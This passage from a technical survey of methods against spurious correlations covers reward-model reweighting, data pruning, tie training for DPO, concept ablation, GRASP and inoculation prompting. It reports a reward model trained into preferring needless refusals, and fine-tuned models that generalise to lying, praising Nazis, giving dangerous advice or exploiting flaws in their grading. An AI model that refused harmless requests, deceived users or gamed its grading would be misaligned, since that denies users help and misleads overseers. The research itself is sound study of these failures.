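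In chat, patterning worked as intended. It made Easy and Hard accuracy almost equal without lowering Normal accuracy. In code, it did not change the bias. On harmless requests that sound harmful, where the correct response is to help, it reversed the bias. The model became 37 points more accurate on Hard comparisons than on Easy ones, and its Normal accuracy fell by almost 17 points. Because of how RM-Bench averages its areas, these requests account for about 4 of the 14 points lost on Easy comparisons.

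A reward model can also lose the bias without getting worse on Easy comparisons if it gets better at judging content. One trained on a later Skywork collection of 40 million pairs scored 97.6%, 96.9% and 93.5% on the three sets. The fall in the Gemma model's score therefore reflects its limited ability to judge content once style stops helping.

### Refusals and the finer target

Because patterning gives every training pair a weight, Wang and colleagues could look for the pairs responsible for the failure on harmless requests. They found 2,112 in which the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. In one, a user asks for a story in which two characters safely put out a campfire, and the rejected response refuses to describe it. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for all pairs, and 27% of them had negative weights. Wang and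 colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in pairs with negative weights and used the weights' absolute values, which trained the model to prefer needless refusals.

Length is a spurious feature in most comparisons, but here it is correlated with usefulness, because a useful answer is naturally longer than a refusal. To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues set the weights of all 2,112 pairs back to 1 and trained again. On harmless requests, the fall in Easy accuracy shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the fall in Normal accuracy from 16.8 to 4.5. The overall gain on Hard comparisons was unaffected, at 14.6 points. Reweighting these pairs therefore caused most but not all of the failure.

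The version with fifteen targets avoided the problem without special treatment of these pairs. Easy accuracy on harmless requests fell by only 1.7 points, and overall accuracy on RM-Bench rose. But it removed less of the bias. In chat, Easy accuracy was 88.5% and Hard accuracy 42.0%, so most of the gap remained. It also lowered the score on RewardBench 2 by 4.3 points, three times as much as the simpler version did. It improved on RM-Bench, which defined its targets, but got worse on RewardBench 2, which suggests that it partly fitted RM-Bench itself. RewardBench 2 is not a fully independent test either, because Wang and colleagues consulted it when choosing the targets and the strength.

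The finer version also downweighted a group of Skywork pairs because they improved Easy accuracy more than Hard accuracy. These pairs looked useful, so downweighting them may have contributed to the loss on RewardBench 2. The finer version upweighted pairs from OffsetBias, a dataset that other researchers had built to counter style bias, which is some evidence that the weights reflect the intended property.

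### Could a simpler correction for length do as well?

In the version with three targets, pairs whose preferred response was longer tended to get lower weights, with a correlation of −0.23. Among pairs of similar length, the correlation between formatting and the weights nearly disappeared, so patterning was mostly correcting for length and for whatever else the susceptibilities captured.

Wang and colleagues compared this with weights based on length alone. In a single run, a model trained with those weights scored 46.3% on Easy comparisons and 72.0% on Hard ones, and lost 9.4 points on RewardBench 2. The comparison is not very informative because the length-based weights were extreme. If the preferred response's length advantage was one standard deviation above average, the pair got a weight of about −1.5, which reversed its label and gave it more influence than an ordinary pair. Wang and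 colleagues acknowledge that a milder correction might work better. Their result leaves open whether a well-tuned length correction could match patterning with far less computation.

That cost is considerable. Estimating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors, and each new target requires another training run. The weights can be reused, though. Wang and colleagues applied the three-target weights from Gemma 2 9B to other models without measuring any new susceptibilities:

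| Model trained with the weights | Hard accuracy | Change on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.5% → 57.6% | −3.2 points |
| Gemma 2 27B | 44.3% → 57.9% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.6% → 49.4% | −0.6 points |

The weights worked about as well on other Gemma models as on the original model, so a developer could compute them on a small model and use them on a larger one. On Meta's Llama, the gain was less than twice its standard error. The weights seem to capture something about how Gemma models respond to the data that mostly doesn't apply to Llama.

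The theory does not guarantee any of these results, because it describes very small changes in weight. The actual weights had a standard deviation of 0.56 with three targets, where 5.3% were negative, and 0.92 with fifteen, where 18.1% were negative. Swapping the two responses is also only a rough substitute for a negative weight. If the model scores the originally preferred response higher by f, the swap pushes e^f times as hard as the negative weight would, or about seven times when f is 2. Wang and colleagues conclude that the theory gives a direction for changing the data, and that experiments have to determine how far to go.

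### Removing a few hard examples

Data pruning removes examples, which amounts to giving them a weight of zero. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, found that a small share of the examples containing a spurious feature can cause most of the network's reliance on it. They measured each example's difficulty early in training as the distance between the network's predicted probabilities and the correct label.

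In one experiment, researchers drew a line through 100 CIFAR-10 training images of one class, or 2% of that class, and then put the same line on test images of another class. When the 100 training images were the hardest in their class, the network assigned almost all the marked test images to the wrong class. When they were the easiest, the network relied on the line at first but later learned to use the object instead, and it made almost no such mistakes. The network has little need for the line in an easy image, but in a hard image the line may be the most useful feature available.

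They repeated the test on text, adding the word "never" to 100 of 57,498 training examples labelled as contradictions. Worst-group accuracy was 67.4% without the added word, 55.2% when it was added to the 100 easiest examples, and 1.0% when it was added to the 100 hardest.

Mulchandani and Kim tested pruning, which removes examples from the training data. They trained a network to tell men from women in portraits where half the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses greatly improved accuracy on women with glasses, while removing the easiest 97% did not help. Pruning the hardest images in each class also worked, without using any information about who wears glasses.

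Pruning the hardest examples works only if the spurious feature is too weak to affect which examples are hard. In Waterbirds, the background is such a strong cue that most images with the usual background are easy, and the hardest tend to be those with the unusual one. Pruning the hardest images would therefore remove many of the 240 images with the unusual background, which discourage the model from relying on the background. A developer who doesn't know about the spurious feature may also not know how strong it is, so they can't be sure that pruning will help.

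For strong spurious features, Mulchandani and Kim used group labels and pruned the hardest examples only within the aligned groups:

| Dataset and training | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 74.8% | 98.1% |
| Waterbirds, pruned | 90.9% | 92.5% |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 65.9% | 82.8% |
| MultiNLI, pruned | 75.9% | 81.1% |

Mulchandani and Kim's Waterbirds result is slightly better than the 90.2% they list for a version of last-layer retraining. But on MultiNLI, the language inference dataset in which negation words accompany contradictions, Sagawa and colleagues' method of concentrating on the worst group reached 77.7%. The Waterbirds gain may not come entirely from removing hard examples, because Mulchandani and Kim also pruned Waterbirds until its two classes were the same size, which can help by itself.

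Difficulty is only an indirect sign that an example teaches the association. *Better than Balancing* describes a more direct method that estimates which training examples contribute most to reliance on the spurious feature and removes them. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing pruning methods designed only to save computation can produce highly biased classifiers.

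## Adding ties to preference training

Tie training adds new preference pairs in which both responses are equally good but differ in spurious features such as length. It leaves the existing pairs unchanged, whereas patterning changes how much each one counts. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposed the method and a theory of why preference training can reward spurious features even when every label is right.

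### How correct labels can reward length

The theory covers both reward models and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on preference pairs. In DPO, a response's score depends on how much more probable training has made it. Either way, if the preferred response's score exceeds the rejected one's by a margin m, the loss on the pair is

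−log σ(m)

where σ again converts a difference in scores to a probability.

Moya and colleagues assume that raters' preferences depend only on core features, so making a response longer without improving it would not change anyone's choice. They also assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, that training can change only the weights, and that the weights change so little that margins stay well below 1.

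For small margins, the loss is close to log 2 − m/2 + m²/8, which is lowest at m = 2. Training then works like fitting a line by least squares, with a target margin of 2 for every pair. A spurious feature can lower the loss by making the margins more equal, even if the core feature already ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose, to use an invented example, that there are only two kinds of preference pair, equally common:

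| Kind of pair | Preferred response's lead in quality | Preferred response's lead in length |
|---|---|---|
| Clear difference in quality | 2 | 0 |
| Small difference in quality | 1 | 1 |

The better response wins every time. But if quality and length each have a weight of 1, every margin is exactly 2, so training settles on those weights. More pairs of the same two kinds would not change this. If the model later compares two responses, one of which is better by 1 but shorter by 2, it scores the better one lower. (The exact loss always rewards a larger margin, so both weights would keep growing, but their ratio would still approach one.)

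For one core and one spurious feature, the general solution is short. Let μ_c and μ_s be the preferred response's average leads in quality and length, a and b the averages of those leads squared, and c the average of their product. With DPO's scaling constant β set to 1, the weight on length is

w_s = 2(a·μ_s − c·μ_c) / (ab − c²)

In the example, a is 2.5, b and c are 0.5, μ_c is 1.5 and μ_s is 0.5, which gives a weight of 1.

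The two terms in the numerator represent the two ways preference training rewards spurious features. Moya and colleagues call the first mean bias, which arises when preferred responses are longer on average. They call the second correlation leakage, which arises when differences in length and quality are positively correlated. Because of the minus sign, the two effects can offset each other. If preferred responses are no longer than rejected ones on average, but are longer when they are much better, the formula gives length a negative weight.

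### When the two channels cancel

Moya and colleagues prove that if either channel is present, the spurious weight is nonzero unless the two terms cancel exactly. A standard model of human raters produces this cancellation, which they treat as a mathematical rarity. In the Bradley–Terry model, raters choose the better response with probability σ(k·x), where x is the difference in quality and k is a constant, so they often choose the worse response when the two are close in quality. For small differences, this gives μ_c = ka/2 and μ_s = kc/2. The numerator is then a·kc/2 − c·ka/2, which is zero however strongly length correlates with quality.

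One of the paper's simulations used raters like this. The spurious weight rose early in training and then drifted down, which is consistent with the calculation.

Whether length gets a weight therefore depends not only on correct labels but also on whether the raters' choices fit the curve that training assumes. In the invented example they don't, because the better response always wins, and real raters probably don't follow the curve exactly either. The model's other features may also miss part of what makes a response good. If length carries information about that part, using length improves the model's predictions even with Bradley–Terry raters. The theorem is therefore likely to apply to much real data, although it doesn't imply that the spurious weight will be large.

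A spurious weight does little harm while the correlation holds. Moya and colleagues divide the model's shortfall in deployment into two errors, one from limited training data and one from the change in the correlation. More data from the same source shrinks the first error towards zero but does not reduce the second.

The assumption of small margins is restrictive because even the target margin of 2 is too large for the approximation to hold. The approximation is accurate only if the features predict the labels too weakly for margins to get near the target. Margins grew past 1 in two of the three simulations where Moya and colleagues tracked them. In one of those two, correcting for the changing shape of the loss restored the match with theory.

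### Why balanced labels shrink a spurious weight

To make a tie, a developer takes two equally good responses that differ in length and picks the "preferred" one at random. The developer then adds the tie to the training data as an ordinary preference pair, without changing the loss. An example and its counterfactual copy would make a perfect tie.

Suppose the model scores the longer response higher by m. If the random label favours the longer response, training pushes m up with strength 1 − σ(m). If it favours the shorter one, training pushes m down with strength σ(m). The average push is downwards, with strength

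½[σ(m) − (1 − σ(m))] = ½ tanh(m/2)

| Margin m | Push up if the label favours the longer response | Push down if it favours the shorter one | Average push down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.48 |

Although the labels on ties are balanced, their effects on the model don't cancel out, because the loss penalises a confident mistake far more than it rewards further confidence in a correct answer. The two responses in a tie have the same core features, so the margin comes entirely from the spurious ones, and training changes only the weights on those. Training on ties therefore moves the weight on length towards zero, whether the model favours longer or shorter responses. With ties alone, the weight would reach zero and stay there.

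Pairs in which the shorter response is better also reduce the weight on length, but they can push it below zero. At a margin of zero they still push with a strength of 0.5, so too many of them would teach the model to prefer short answers. The same would happen if the developer always labelled the shorter response in a tie as preferred.

Suppose that ties make up 30% of the training data in the invented example and that the responses in each tie differ in length by 1. The weight on length falls from 1 to 0.48, while the weight on quality rises from 1 to 1.10. The response that is better by 1 but shorter by 2 now scores 0.14 higher than its rival, so the model chooses correctly. Quality gains weight because length had partly substituted for it in predicting preferences. Without length as a feature, quality would have had a weight of 1.2. Moya and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations,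 where adding ties brought the core weights about 80% closer to those learned without spurious features.

They also derived a general limit on the weight that remains. Let α be the share of ordinary pairs in the data, λ the average squared difference in spurious features within ordinary pairs, and τ the same average within ties. In the simplest case, where these differences are equally large in every spurious direction,

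new weight / old weight ≤ αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)τ)

Making 30% of the data ties cuts the spurious weight by at least 30% if τ equals λ, and by at least 68% if τ is five times λ. Ties with large spurious differences therefore reduce the weight more. The proof also assumes that adding ties does not strengthen the combined pull of the two channels. The reductions in simulated linear models matched the formula.

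### Results for neural networks and a language model

Moya and colleagues then tested the method on models that don't satisfy the assumptions. In one experiment, each item had a hidden quality and a set of core and spurious features. A random nonlinear function mixed these features together, and a small neural network received the result. One spurious feature tracked quality with much less noise than the core features did, so using it was the best way to predict the labels.

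After ordinary training, accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on aligned pairs than on conflicting ones. When the spurious correlation was reversed, accuracy was only about 25%, and it did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. When ties made up a quarter of the data, accuracy under reversal rose to about 70%, although ties helped little when the training set was small. The gap between aligned and conflicting pairs was still about 45 points, so the network still relied heavily on the spurious features.

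The language-model experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, and an invented task of choosing the better of two hotels for a traveller. A hotel's true quality depended on its price, distance, star rating and amenities. Seven other details were spurious, including the street number, the age of the building and the size of the lobby. In the training data, these details correlated almost perfectly with quality, so better hotels had newer buildings and larger lobbies.

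Moya and colleagues trained the model with DPO on 5,000 ordinary pairs, either alone or with enough ties added to make up 30% of the total. Each tie was a pair of hotels of nearly equal quality. In "informative" ties, one hotel had the most attractive spurious details and the other had the least attractive. In "non-informative" ties, the spurious details followed quality as usual, so they hardly differed between the two hotels.

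| Training data | Same correlation as in training | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With non-informative ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| With informative ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |

Informative ties raised accuracy under reversal by 23 points without lowering accuracy on the original distribution. The extra data can't explain the whole gain, because both kinds of tie added the same number of pairs. In a separate set of runs, accuracy under reversal rose from 64.1% with no ties to about 75.5% when ties were 10% of the data, and to 86.4% when they were half.

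The model trained on informative ties did better with the correlation reversed than with it removed, which is odd because a model that ignored the spurious details would do equally well in both cases. It may have learned to prefer hotels with unattractive details, but a slight remaining preference for attractive details could produce the same pattern. When the correlation is reversed, two hotels of similar quality also have similar spurious details, so a weak preference rarely changes the answer. When the details are random, they can differ greatly between two similar hotels, so even a weak preference can change the answer.

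### Choosing the most useful ties

A tie with a margin of 0.2 pushes only about an eighth as hard as one with a margin of 2, so many randomly chosen ties have little effect. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train a model on ordinary pairs alone and use it to score a pool of candidate ties. They then train a new model from the same starting point on the ordinary pairs and the selected ties, and compare two rules for selecting them.

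The influence rule estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's reliance on spurious features, measured by the average square of what those features contribute to the margin. The estimate combines the strength and direction of each tie's push, after allowing for how the other weights would readjust. Like Fast Model Debiasing, it requires the inverse of the Hessian. Some ties have a negative influence, meaning they would increase the total reliance. If the ties carry little weight in training, their influences add up, so the best set of k ties contains the k with the largest influence. If they carry more weight, their influences overlap, because training on one tie reduces the margin on similar ones.

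The other rule, pure margin selection, picks the ties with the largest margins in either direction. It needs only the model's scores and no information about which features are spurious. If the spurious differences in the pool follow a normal distribution shaped like the one in the ordinary pairs, a tie's expected influence is proportional to

m · tanh(m/2)

By this formula, a tie with a margin of 2 is worth about 76 ties with a margin of 0.2. Its push is only about eight times as strong, but its two options are also more likely to differ in the features the model relies on most.

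In linear models, the predicted influences were accurate. They had the right sign for 99.8% of ties, and the overall error was 4.2%. Pure margin selection did about as well as the influence rule in most settings and better on one of the language-model tasks. The table compares it with random selection, judged by accuracy with the spurious correlation reversed:

| Setting | Ties chosen by margin | Random ties needed for the same accuracy |
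|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 100 | about 300 |
| Small neural network | 500 | more than 1,500 |
| Llama, hotels | 300 | more than 750 |
| Llama, emojis | 500 | more than 750 |

The hotel task was harder than the original one. Each hotel's quality included a random component that its description did not mention but its spurious details partly revealed. Ordinary training gave only 30.5% accuracy under reversal, compared with 64% in the earlier experiment. With 500 ties, accuracy was 92.1% when they were chosen by margin and 74.6% when they were chosen at random. Using all 2,000 ties in the pool gave 95.3%. A single run on Qwen3-4B, a larger model, showed a similar advantage for choosing 500 ties by margin, with 62.6% accuracy compared with 27.2% for random choice.

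In the emoji task, each prompt had one safe and one unsafe response, and the safe one usually contained more small blue diamonds. Each tie paired a safe response with a copy that had no diamonds. Even with all 2,000 ties, the model still relied on the diamonds. Its accuracy was 92.6% with the original correlation (down from 96.1% before the ties), 84.0% with no correlation and 75.5% with the correlation reversed.

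Selection reduces the number of ties used in training, but it requires an earlier training run and a score for every tie in the pool. This suits a developer who has already trained a model and found it biased. The developer could also continue training that model instead of starting again. Moya, Matlia and colleagues found that this choice made almost no difference in linear models and the small neural network. On the hotel task, continued training worked better with few ties and worse with many. With 100 ties chosen by margin, accuracy under reversal was 67.3% after continued training and 55.9% for a new model. With all 2,000 ties, the figures were 80.2% and 95.3%. The average squared margin between hotel descriptions that differed only in spurious details was 27.4 after ordinary training and 0.5 in a new model trained with all the ties. When the biased model was trained further with the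 same ties, this margin rose to 32.8, even though accuracy without the correlation improved from 73.4% to 86.9%. Longer training can increase the margins on every pair, which may explain part of the rise. Still, the improved accuracy did not mean that the model had stopped responding to the spurious details.

### Recognising equal quality

One objection is that tie training merely weakens the spurious correlation in the dataset, which is easy only if someone can already tell good responses from ones that just look good, and in the hardest cases nobody can. A language model may learn to produce answers that look good to a fallible judge. If the same judge selects the ties, the tied responses will look equally good but may differ in quality.

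The method's developers reply that the change to the data is unusually easy to make. Nobody has to list the spurious features, because ties reduce the weight on every spurious feature that differs between the tied responses, including features no one has thought of. Inoculation prompting, covered in the next section, requires the developer to describe the unwanted behaviour. To create ties, raters could mark two responses as about equally good, or a language model could rewrite a response in many ways without changing its quality. Ties also avoid the failure that patterning had with refusals, since a helpful answer and a needless refusal are not equally good and would not form a tie.

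The two responses don't have to match exactly in quality. In a linear simulation, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues used near-ties that differed slightly in core features and much more in spurious ones, and the spurious weights still fell about as predicted. Random labels may also be safer than asking the judge which of two nearly equal responses is slightly better. A judge's preference for length would have the most effect on such close calls, and the resulting labels could increase the weight on length.

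But the developers concede that tie training does not help find equally good responses. It is meant for models that learn the wrong lesson from correct preferences, and it cannot correct a judge whose preferences are wrong. They see a benefit when a careful judge selects the ties and a hastier one labels the ordinary pairs. The ties can then reduce the weight the model gives to features that impress only the hasty judge, but not to features that also fool the careful one.

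In the invented example, suppose a judge counts one unit of extra length as worth half a unit of quality. This judge will call two responses equal when one is longer by 1 and worse by 0.5. Random labels on such pairs push the model towards scoring them equally, which happens when the weight on length is half the weight on quality. This is better than the equal weights from ordinary training, but more ties from the same judge would not bring the weight on length to zero.

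Mistaken ties could be a particular problem for pure margin selection. If one response in a supposed tie is much better, a good model will score it much higher, and the rule will select the pair because of its large margin. Training would then teach the model to ignore a real difference in quality. The experiments on selection could not reveal this problem, because their ties came from edits designed to leave quality unchanged. Neither study tested ties that human raters had chosen from ordinary preference data, and Moya, Semendinger and colleagues list as an open question how much mismatch tie training can tolerate.

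## Keeping fine-tuning from teaching the association

Tie training adds examples to the data. Two other methods keep the flawed examples and their responses but change the conditions under which the model learns from them. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) blocks the model's internal representation of an unwanted concept during fine-tuning. Inoculation prompting inserts a request for the unwanted behaviour into the training prompts. The developer removes the block or the request after training.

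Both methods keep fine-tuning from creating or strengthening an association, but neither removes one the model has already learned, so a link learned in pretraining may survive both. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) also distinguishes its method from unlearning, because the unwanted trait can still leak into the trained model.

### Projecting out a concept

*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) introduced an early version of CAFT. Like Dreyer and colleagues' gradient penalty, it relies on directions in a model's activations that represent particular concepts.

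CAFT's developers look for these directions with two tools. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A person then reads the texts that activate each direction most strongly and picks those directions that seem to represent the unwanted concept. The texts come from the training data or from a fine-tuned model's answers to general questions, so nobody needs examples of the unwanted behaviour.

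If u is one such direction, with length 1, and a is the list of activations, CAFT replaces a with

a′ = a − (u · a)u

For example, if u is (0.6, 0.8) and a is (5, 0), then u · a is 3 and a′ is (3.2, −2.4), which has no component along u. For several directions, the formula becomes a′ = a − UUᵀa, where the columns of U are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same space as the original directions.

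At every step of fine-tuning, the projection removes the component along u from both the activations and the gradient that reaches the earlier layers through a′. Those layers therefore get no signal through a′ to express the concept more strongly along u. The weights that take a′ as input can't learn to respond to the concept because it is absent from a′. After training, the developer removes the projection and the model runs normally.

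### Tasks that the data leaves ambiguous

Casademunt and colleagues tested CAFT on two tasks in which the spurious association held in every fine-tuning example. In the gender-bias task, the model had to choose the grammatically correct pronoun for a sentence, but that pronoun always matched the gender stereotype of the profession mentioned. In the double multiple-choice task, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, with two sets of answers. The model had to learn to answer one question and ignore the other, but during training the correct option was the same for both.

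When the test data reversed the association, models trained with ordinary fine-tuning answered incorrectly on the gender-bias task and on most versions of the double multiple-choice task. Casademunt and colleagues report that ablating SAE features eliminated the spurious correlation in the first task and succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of the second. In some cases, accuracy rose from nearly zero to nearly 100%.

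These results are striking because the training data contained no conflicting examples. Lin and colleagues proved that such data can't show which feature is spurious. In CAFT, the person who decides which directions to remove supplies that information.

Projecting out a spurious feature depends on someone finding a direction that represents it without also representing the core feature, because projecting out a shared direction removes both. In one version of the task where this failed, the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from a question about pronouns, and the developers could not find features that separated the two concepts.

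A test on clinical text is separate evidence that the choice of concept matters. *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable* (2026) compares two versions of a related method, each of which blocked the same number of features. Blocking features related to artifacts in the records improved the model's predictions, while blocking features related to mortality made them worse, so the benefit did not come simply from restricting what the model could learn.

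### Emergent misalignment

The same approach can address a broader failure. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling the user may also start to praise Nazis, lie and give dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. It is an example of unwanted generalisation, in which training on a narrow task changes behaviour far outside it.

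*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* treats emergent misalignment as a spurious association. The insecure code was generated to look like the work of someone hiding malicious intent, so the task always came with a malicious persona. A model's answer y to a prompt x can be written as a mixture over the personas p it might adopt:

P(y | x) = Σ P(y | x, p) · P(p | x)

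If fine-tuning raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, not only for coding requests, the model will misbehave on unrelated questions. In support of this account, Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in ordinary tests when the user asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes, which meant that the code no longer implied malice.

Fine-tuning data doesn't have to be harmful to cause emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues produced it by training a model to express unusual tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on popular tastes did not have this effect.

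*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, the full paper on CAFT, reports a tenfold reduction in misaligned answers with no loss of performance on the training task. The developers found directions that responded to text about crime, violence and secrets, and projected them out. With directions found by PCA, misalignment fell 18-fold in a Qwen coding model and 6-fold in a Mistral model. Directions chosen by people worked better than random ones, and training on fewer examples did not achieve the same result.

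A later comparison on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters suggests that there was some cost. Here the ability to write insecure code stands in for a skill that the developer wants to keep:

| Fine-tuning method | Misaligned share of coherent answers | Insecure code on request |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
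| GRASP, described below | 0.0% | 92.3% |

CAFT with PCA reduced misalignment by seven-eighths but lowered the task score by nine points. CAFT with SAE features, which had worked better on the multiple-choice tasks, reduced misalignment by less than half.

### When the model works around the projection

A model can also keep using the concept despite the projection. The directions may capture only part of the concept, or later layers may compute it again from other information. Even a perfect projection would rule out only one generalisation, and the model could learn another that is just as unwanted.

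*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) also tests CAFT. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject leaves a trace of that subject in a model's activations. The researchers trained three small models on documents containing invented facts and projected out the five main directions of the trace at a middle layer. The trace weakened only modestly and remained substantial in all three models.

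The training method matters too. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Drake and Eberstadt projected out a single persona direction during fine-tuning. When they trained only LoRA's added parameters, misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction instead left it at 4.4%. When they trained all the parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model, misalignment fell from 21.4% to 9.8%, so nearly half remained.

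Drake and Eberstadt also tried pushing the activations away from the persona during training instead of setting their persona component to zero. Misalignment rose from about 24% to about 51%. The model may have learned to counteract the push during training and continued to do so after the push was removed.

GRASP, the method in the last row of the table, is based on a different objection to CAFT, that a model may need the blocked concept for the task itself. GRASP therefore leaves the activations alone and restricts how the weights can change.

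It begins with an ordinary LoRA fine-tune and takes the largest component of each resulting weight change, a matrix uvᵀ that responds to one input direction v and writes to one output direction u. The developer then discards that model and trains a new one from the same starting point, replacing the gradient g of each weight matrix with

g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ uvᵀ

where ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩ measures how much of the gradient lies along that component. The new model can still use what it learned about the concept in pretraining, but fine-tuning adds almost no new reliance on it.

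GRASP doesn't need labels for the spurious feature. Instead, it assumes that the feature pushes the weights in much the same direction on every example, and more strongly than the task does, while the task's effect is spread over many directions. This is plausible for a persona that runs through a varied dataset. If the task were simple and the spurious feature weak, the largest component could come from the task, and GRASP would then stop the model from learning the task.

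GRASP also reduced a political side effect of fine-tuning on financial advice from Reddit, 70% of which leaned right. The probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political questions rose from 0.336 to 0.473 after ordinary fine-tuning, to 0.459 with projection of the activations, and to 0.397 with GRASP. The quality of the financial advice fell from 1.69 on a five-point scale to 0.77 after ordinary fine-tuning and to 0.99 with GRASP, so GRASP only limited the damage from poor training data.

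### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting needs no access to activations. Tan and colleagues developed it independently of Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), whose paper is also called *Inoculation Prompting*. Given a training example with prompt x and response y, the developer adds to x an instruction to produce the unwanted feature of y. The model trains on the altered prompt x′ and the unchanged response y. In use, it receives prompts without the instruction.

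In their simplest experiment, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals on unrelated questions. When every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it answered unrelated questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

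The separation wasn't perfect. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also weakened its use of capitals, though this did not happen in a smaller Qwen model. In another experiment, half the answers in the data were in Spanish and half in French. When only the Spanish examples included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model reliably answered in French.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method on a spurious association like the one in Waterbirds. They trained Llama 3 8B to rate the sentiment of restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. Each review came with tags listing its topics. In the training data, every review tagged "ambiance" had a rating of 3 or 4, and every other review had a rating of 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed the pattern, so a model that relied on the tag would do badly.

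The inoculation was a sentence added to the training prompts, saying that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. The best wording recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious association. Naming food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse. Stating the pattern as a fact worked better than telling the model to give those reviews higher ratings. The results are averages over at least ten training runs, which makes them some of the best-replicated evidence for the method.

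However, the association did not disappear. When the test prompt again said that ambiance went with higher ratings, the inoculated model relied on the tag more than a model trained without inoculation did. It had learned to use the association when told to and to use it less otherwise.

### Why an instruction can reduce learning

The proposed explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. If a model already answers in Spanish when told to, Spanish answers produce little loss and so little pressure to change the weights. The model does not yet predict the capitals, so training still teaches those. Shortcuts block the learning of core features in much the same way, and inoculation uses this effect to keep the model from learning the unwanted trait.

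Wichers and colleagues express the idea in a formula. Let T* be the level of a trait in the training responses, and T_s the level that the original model shows when given the instruction. After inoculated training, the trait changes in ordinary use by about

k · (T* − T_s)

where k is the share of the learned change that carries over to prompts without the instruction.

In an invented example, suppose an unwanted trait scores 90 out of 100 in the training responses. The original model scores 10 on it normally and 80 when instructed to show the trait. If k is 0.8, inoculated training raises the trait by 0.8 × (90 − 80) = 8 points, to 18, whereas ordinary training could raise it to 90. A wanted trait that also scores 90 in the responses, but that the instruction leaves at 10, rises by 0.8 × (90 − 10) = 64 points, to 74.

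The formula also predicts that the model will learn neither trait if the instruction brings out the wanted one as well. Wichers and colleagues observed this when they trained a model on responses that were both empathetic and playful. Asking for playfulness kept the model from learning playfulness, but also from learning empathy, probably because playful answers tend to be empathetic. When the responses were playful and brief, asking for brevity kept the model from learning brevity, but it still learned almost all the playfulness.

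An experiment by Tan and colleagues supports the explanation more directly. They first taught a model that "You are Bob" meant answering in Spanish and "You are Alice" meant answering in capital letters. They then trained it on answers written in Spanish, in capital letters. "You are Bob" inoculated against Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction did, although it doesn't mention a language. "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on capitals.

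The same reasoning may apply to emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples, which greatly reduced broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code, on answers that exploit flaws in their grading, and on the unusual tastes. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. Preventative steering works similarly on activations, adding the unwanted direction during training and then removing it. This is the reverse of the push that increased misalignment in Drake and Eberstadt's experiment.

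Since the explanation depends on T_s, a developer should be able to choose an instruction by checking how strongly it brings out the unwanted behaviour before training. In Wichers and colleagues' experiments, the strength of this effect correlated with the instruction's later success at 0.90 for the restaurant reviews and between 0.57 and 0.69 in three other settings. The check failed for a base model that did not follow instructions. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that prompts meant to bring out misalignment often did not, perhaps because the model refused them. Small changes in wording can also matter. In a test on sycophancy, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective.

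### The effect of any fixed prompt

Some of the measured benefit comes from repeating the same sentence in every training prompt, regardless of what the sentence says. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, point out that a model trained this way may learn to show its new behaviour mainly when that sentence is present. Every trait then looks weaker when the model is tested without it.

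Both original papers had included controls for this. Tan and colleagues used a prompt that closely resembled an effective one but did not mention errors in the code, and it did not prevent misalignment. Riché and Warncke repeated and extended seven of the experiments with more controls, including irrelevant facts such as "Honey never spoils". They graded the evidence for two effects:

| Experiment | Irrelevant prompts suppressed some traits | Inoculation also suppressed the wanted trait |
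|---|---|---|
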